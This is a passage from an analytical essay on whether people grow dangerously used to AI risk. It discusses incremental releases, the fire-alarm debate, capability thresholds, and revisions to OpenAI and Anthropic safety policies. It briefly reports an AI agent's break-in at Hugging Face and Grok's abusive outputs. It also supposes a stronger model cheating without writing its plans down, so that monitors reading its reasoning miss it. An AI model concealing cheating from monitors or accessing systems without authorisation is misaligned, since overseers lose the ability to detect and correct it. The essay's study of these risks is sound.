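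Suppose criminals start using a chatbot to write scam emails. The company can train the next version to refuse, and banks can warn their customers, while the chatbot still can't do anything worse than write emails. If the company had kept its AI in the laboratory until it could also phone the victims and move their money, everyone would have had to learn about all three abilities at once. None of this learning requires public alarm, so if it works well enough, the fifth premise is false.

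However, institutions need enough time between steps. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a law takes two years to pass, the models in use when it comes into force will have about 100 times the time horizon of the models that prompted it (2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100). OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that a slower transition would be easier to make safe. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says it wants an organisation that would enable the world to slow development of the most advanced AI when necessary.

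People also have to encounter each step to learn from it, but OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense".

### No obvious step at which to stop

A company that compares each model only with the last one may eventually release something it would have refused to release at the start. Suppose each new model is 10% more dangerous than the last, and the company accepts increases of up to 10%. After 24 releases, its model will be about ten times as dangerous as the original (1.1^24 ≈ 9.8), although every release followed the rule. A fixed limit of three times the original danger would have stopped the twelfth release (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1). This can happen even if everyone at the company remembers the original model, because the rule uses a moving baseline.

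Small risks also add up. If each of 24 releases carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 21% (1 − 0.99^24 ≈ 0.21). Splitting one large advance into 24 small releases is safer only if the company learns enough from each release to reduce the risk of later ones.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, criticised the company's 2025 document on similar grounds. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Gradual progress makes such evidence hard to find, because each model closely resembles the previous one, which did no obvious harm.

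OpenAI says it would change course if the risks came to outweigh the benefits. It could test a model only in secure settings or give it only to trusted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But this promise doesn't help much unless OpenAI also says how it will recognise when the risks have become too great.

### Smoke without a fire alarm

People may fail to act on a danger even when they have noticed it and are worried. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, argued this in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room.

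A student who was alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for a student who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Among eight groups of three real students, someone responded in only three groups. The other five groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had been as likely to respond as a student alone, at least one person would have responded in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98).

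Yudkowsky argues that nobody wanted to look panicky. Each student tried to seem calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw only other people trying to seem calm. A fire alarm solves this by creating "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows there may be a fire, knows that the others know, and so on. Alarms are usually false, so they are weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but they let people leave the building without embarrassment.

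He thinks AI will never provide such a signal, because people can always dispute what an achievement means. As with the AI effect, sceptics can say after each new feat that the task was easier than it seemed. Experts may not see the danger coming either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. AI researchers will also always find their work difficult, because companies pay them to do what existing tools can't do easily.

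If Yudkowsky is right, people could respond too weakly to AI without any shift in their baselines. Gradual releases would still make matters worse, because no single release would give everyone a reason to act at the same time. But the remedy would be different. Learning that her colleagues were worried too might help a worried programmer, while reminding her what AI was like in 2022 wouldn't help much. Pollsters could test this by asking people how worried they are and how worried they think others are. If most people underestimate everyone else's worry, they are in much the same position as the students.

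Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that people don't usually need a fire alarm, even for fires. Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious. But in a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed even though a fire alarm was also ringing. When alarms do work, it may be because they wake people up, make an unbearable noise, or show that someone in authority wants everyone to leave.

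Grace thinks concern normally spreads without a decisive moment. When there might be a fire, for example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another sniffs the air, and a third goes to look. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, began with a few worried scientists and led to the Asilomar conference, although other scientists objected throughout. Gradual releases could help concern spread by giving worried people something specific to point to, such as what a model did to a website, which is more persuasive than a bad feeling about AI.

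American opinion since 2022 gives each of them some support. Concern jumped after ChatGPT's launch without any undeniable sign of danger, but Pew's measure of it then levelled off. If concern was spreading from person to person, as Grace describes, something limited the spread.

### Early systems as warnings

Another possible advantage of slow progress is that weak systems may misbehave before strong ones exist, when people can still survive the consequences and fix the problem. This helps only if people treat the misbehaviour as a warning. If an AI agent steals a password and does no damage, one manager may conclude that agents are dangerous, and another that stolen passwords aren't serious.

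OpenAI did treat the break-in at Hugging Face as a warning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It later stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. The company also slowed down because it had found signs that its next model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking.

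The chatbot Grok got a weaker response in July 2025, when it called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abusive posts for hours after its owner released an untested update. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that the company soon put it back online, and that millions of people went on asking it factual questions. They may have thought the company had fixed the problem, or that an abusive chatbot could still be useful. But the episode shows that even shocking misbehaviour doesn't necessarily change how people use AI.

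Engineers can also learn the wrong lesson from a warning. If a weak model openly writes that it plans to cheat, they may learn to catch cheating by reading what the model writes. A stronger model might cheat without writing anything down, so the number of detected cases would fall and the engineers might relax just as the problem got worse. OpenAI says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems".

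### If AI is a normal technology

Growing used to something can be a sign that people have understood it. If a woman was nervous the first time she took a lift and now reads her phone on the way up, she has correctly learned that lifts are safe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people should see AI in a similar way, as a tool they can keep under control.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, but still an important one. The paper distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each takes time, so it predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. If it is right, people will have time to adapt, and they are not mistaken to stay calm about each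 new model.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that society could overreact. They think drastic measures meant to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They would rather reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society can withstand accidents and misuse of any kind.

Their work also gives a reason to doubt the fifth premise, because some institutions are cautious whether or not the public is alarmed. They found that organisations predicting outcomes such as child maltreatment or reoffending still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is safety. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators also routinely check medical devices.

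The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but doctors can open ChatGPT on their own. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Routine checks offer little protection against a product that people adopt without asking their institution.

The group disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about the future. It expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years of its reply, after which experience with earlier models would be a poor guide. This wouldn't require a sudden jump. The group compares progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though each point is hardly higher than the one a millimetre away.

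The reply also cites a 3 March 2020 article by the economist Tyler Cowen about two ways of thinking about COVID. "Growthers" extrapolated from the rapid spread of the virus, while "base-raters" relied on the fact that the world usually doesn't change very quickly. The base-raters' rule works most of the time, but it failed badly that month. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, but argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of being safe.

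Recent evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The rapid growth in time horizons since GPT-5 fits the AI Futures Project's expectations better, but Naam's far lower estimates for work inside OpenAI and Google support the view that progress on tests is slow to reach the workplace. Even someone who is right to be calm about the AI she uses today could be wrong to be calm about the AI of 2028.

### Has the risk fallen, or only the reaction?

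People can reasonably grow calmer about a risk if it has fallen, or if new evidence shows that it was always lower than they thought. Their calm is harmful habituation if the risk is at least as high as before and they have no new evidence that it is acceptable.

The bank that lets an AI agent handle its payments can illustrate the difference.

| What happens at the bank | What happens to the risk | Why staff accept it |
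|---|---|---|
| A person must now approve every large payment | It falls | Sound adjustment |
| Outside experts try for months to make the agent steal, and fail | It proves lower than staff feared | Sound adjustment |
| The agent gains access to more accounts each month, and nothing has gone wrong yet | It rises | Harmful habituation |
| Staff are still worried, but rival banks use the same agent | It stays the same | Competition |

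Users can easily confuse the risk of one action with the total risk. If a bank's AI agent starts making half as many mistakes per payment but handles ten times as many payments, it will make five times as many mistakes overall. A clerk who checks a few payments a day will see the agent becoming more reliable, while the bank loses more money.

The test also has to be applied to each model separately. It was reasonable to stop worrying about GPT-2, which turned out to be far weaker than models that millions of people now use, but that is no reason to relax about Astra. The safety record of earlier models is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, so testers need to find out directly what the new model can do and whether its safeguards work.

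### Action without alarm, and alarm without action

The fourth premise is too strong if it means that officials act only when the public is alarmed. The US government put Fable 5 under export controls in June 2026, but the Annenberg panel found no increase between spring and summer in how much harm Americans expected from AI. Grace gives an older example. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that CFCs, chemicals then common in spray cans, were depleting the ozone layer. The report seems to have led several countries to ban CFCs.

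The premise still fits both cases if it is weakened to require alarm only among a few people in the right positions. Some scientists were already concerned about ozone before the report, and the officials who restricted Fable 5 may have been very worried. If that is right, it matters whether experts and officials get used to AI, even if most of the public doesn't.

Society can also do little about a problem that worries many people. The AI Futures Project lists climate change, America's federal debt, antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing as problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled. People knew about most of these long before they became so hard to solve. Similarly, nine in ten Americans wanted guardrails for AI in September 2026, but two months later their president still opposed "robust regulation".

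These cases make alarm a less promising remedy, though they don't refute the premise. Even if someone frightened the public about AI, people might still not want to pay for the solution.

### Thresholds that companies set in advance

Companies can decide how to respond to a dangerous ability before any model has it. In a "capability threshold", a company describes the ability and commits to certain safeguards once a model reaches it. Like the record of whether the lake froze, a threshold turns a gradual change into a yes or no. It also avoids some of the embarrassment of looking afraid in Yudkowsky's smoky room. Grace notes that people can promise in advance to leave if the alarm goes off, or write a cautious rule long before an emergency, without seeming frightened.

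OpenAI first published its thresholds in December 2023, in its Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two levels OpenAI adopted in April 2025. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm more effective, while one with "Critical" capability could create new ways.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's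 first Critical model, and OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards.

This is probably the best evidence against the fifth premise. OpenAI had chosen the threshold in advance and acted before the public had a chance to see what Astra could do. However, the break-in at Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier, so OpenAI's staff may have been unusually cautious. Reaching the threshold also led to extra safeguards and research delays, but OpenAI did not decide to withhold the model from the public. Whether that was enough depends on how well the safeguards work.

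Some safeguards now work even if nobody is worried at the time. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI said in November that it trains its models without an internet connection. If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, they stop the work automatically. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

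Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, has a similar system of "critical capability levels". Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic explained in its policy changelog in April 2026 that a model would reach the research threshold if it doubled the rate of progress in AI capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024.

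A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speedup, which is close to the threshold of 2 and uncertain enough that an honest evaluator could place the company above or below it.

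### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

Companies can also change the thresholds, or what they promise to do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause development if it couldn't meet the required standards. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

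Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked, fix what hadn't, and make its decisions more transparent. The company now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. If one careful company pauses while its rivals continue, less careful developers may release the same dangerous models.

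*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had helped shape the original policy, also defended the change. It argued for judging each revision on its merits rather than treating change as bad in itself. If critics punish every revision, companies may avoid admitting mistakes or make only modest promises in the first place.

Critics objected that a promise should hold even when it becomes hard to keep. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had spoken to Anthropic employees about the old policy, and none had said that it depended on other companies doing the same. The commenter called the change from an unconditional to a conditional commitment "massive". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many well-informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer trusted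 any AI company's safety commitments.

Anthropic didn't give a fall in the risk from powerful AI as one of its reasons, so this wasn't sound adjustment to a lower risk. But it isn't clear evidence of habituation either, because a company can still worry about a danger and decide that it can't stop alone. Bank staff who accept a risky agent because their rivals use it are in the same position. Thresholds set in advance keep a company from forgetting its original standards, but not from giving in to competitive pressure.

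OpenAI had already allowed for competition in its April 2025 revision. It had previously said it wouldn't release a model with more than "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. If several companies adopted such a rule, the least cautious could lower the standard for the rest.

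OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle the risk through other policies. The original Critical threshold for persuasion covered a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society would have to deal with part of this problem but thought OpenAI still needed a threshold for it. That September, Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

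Smaller revisions can be harder to judge. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued that rushing made the tests worse, which may well be true. But models improve a lot in six months, and normalisation of deviance can also begin with relaxing a deadline after missing it.

Anthropic keeps its old policies online and marks the changes in many of the new ones, so outsiders can check each revision. By July 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect, the company had published at least nine versions in under three years. A reader who compares each version only with the last could approve every change and still miss how much the policy has changed overall. To see that, the reader would have to compare the latest version with the one from September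 2023.
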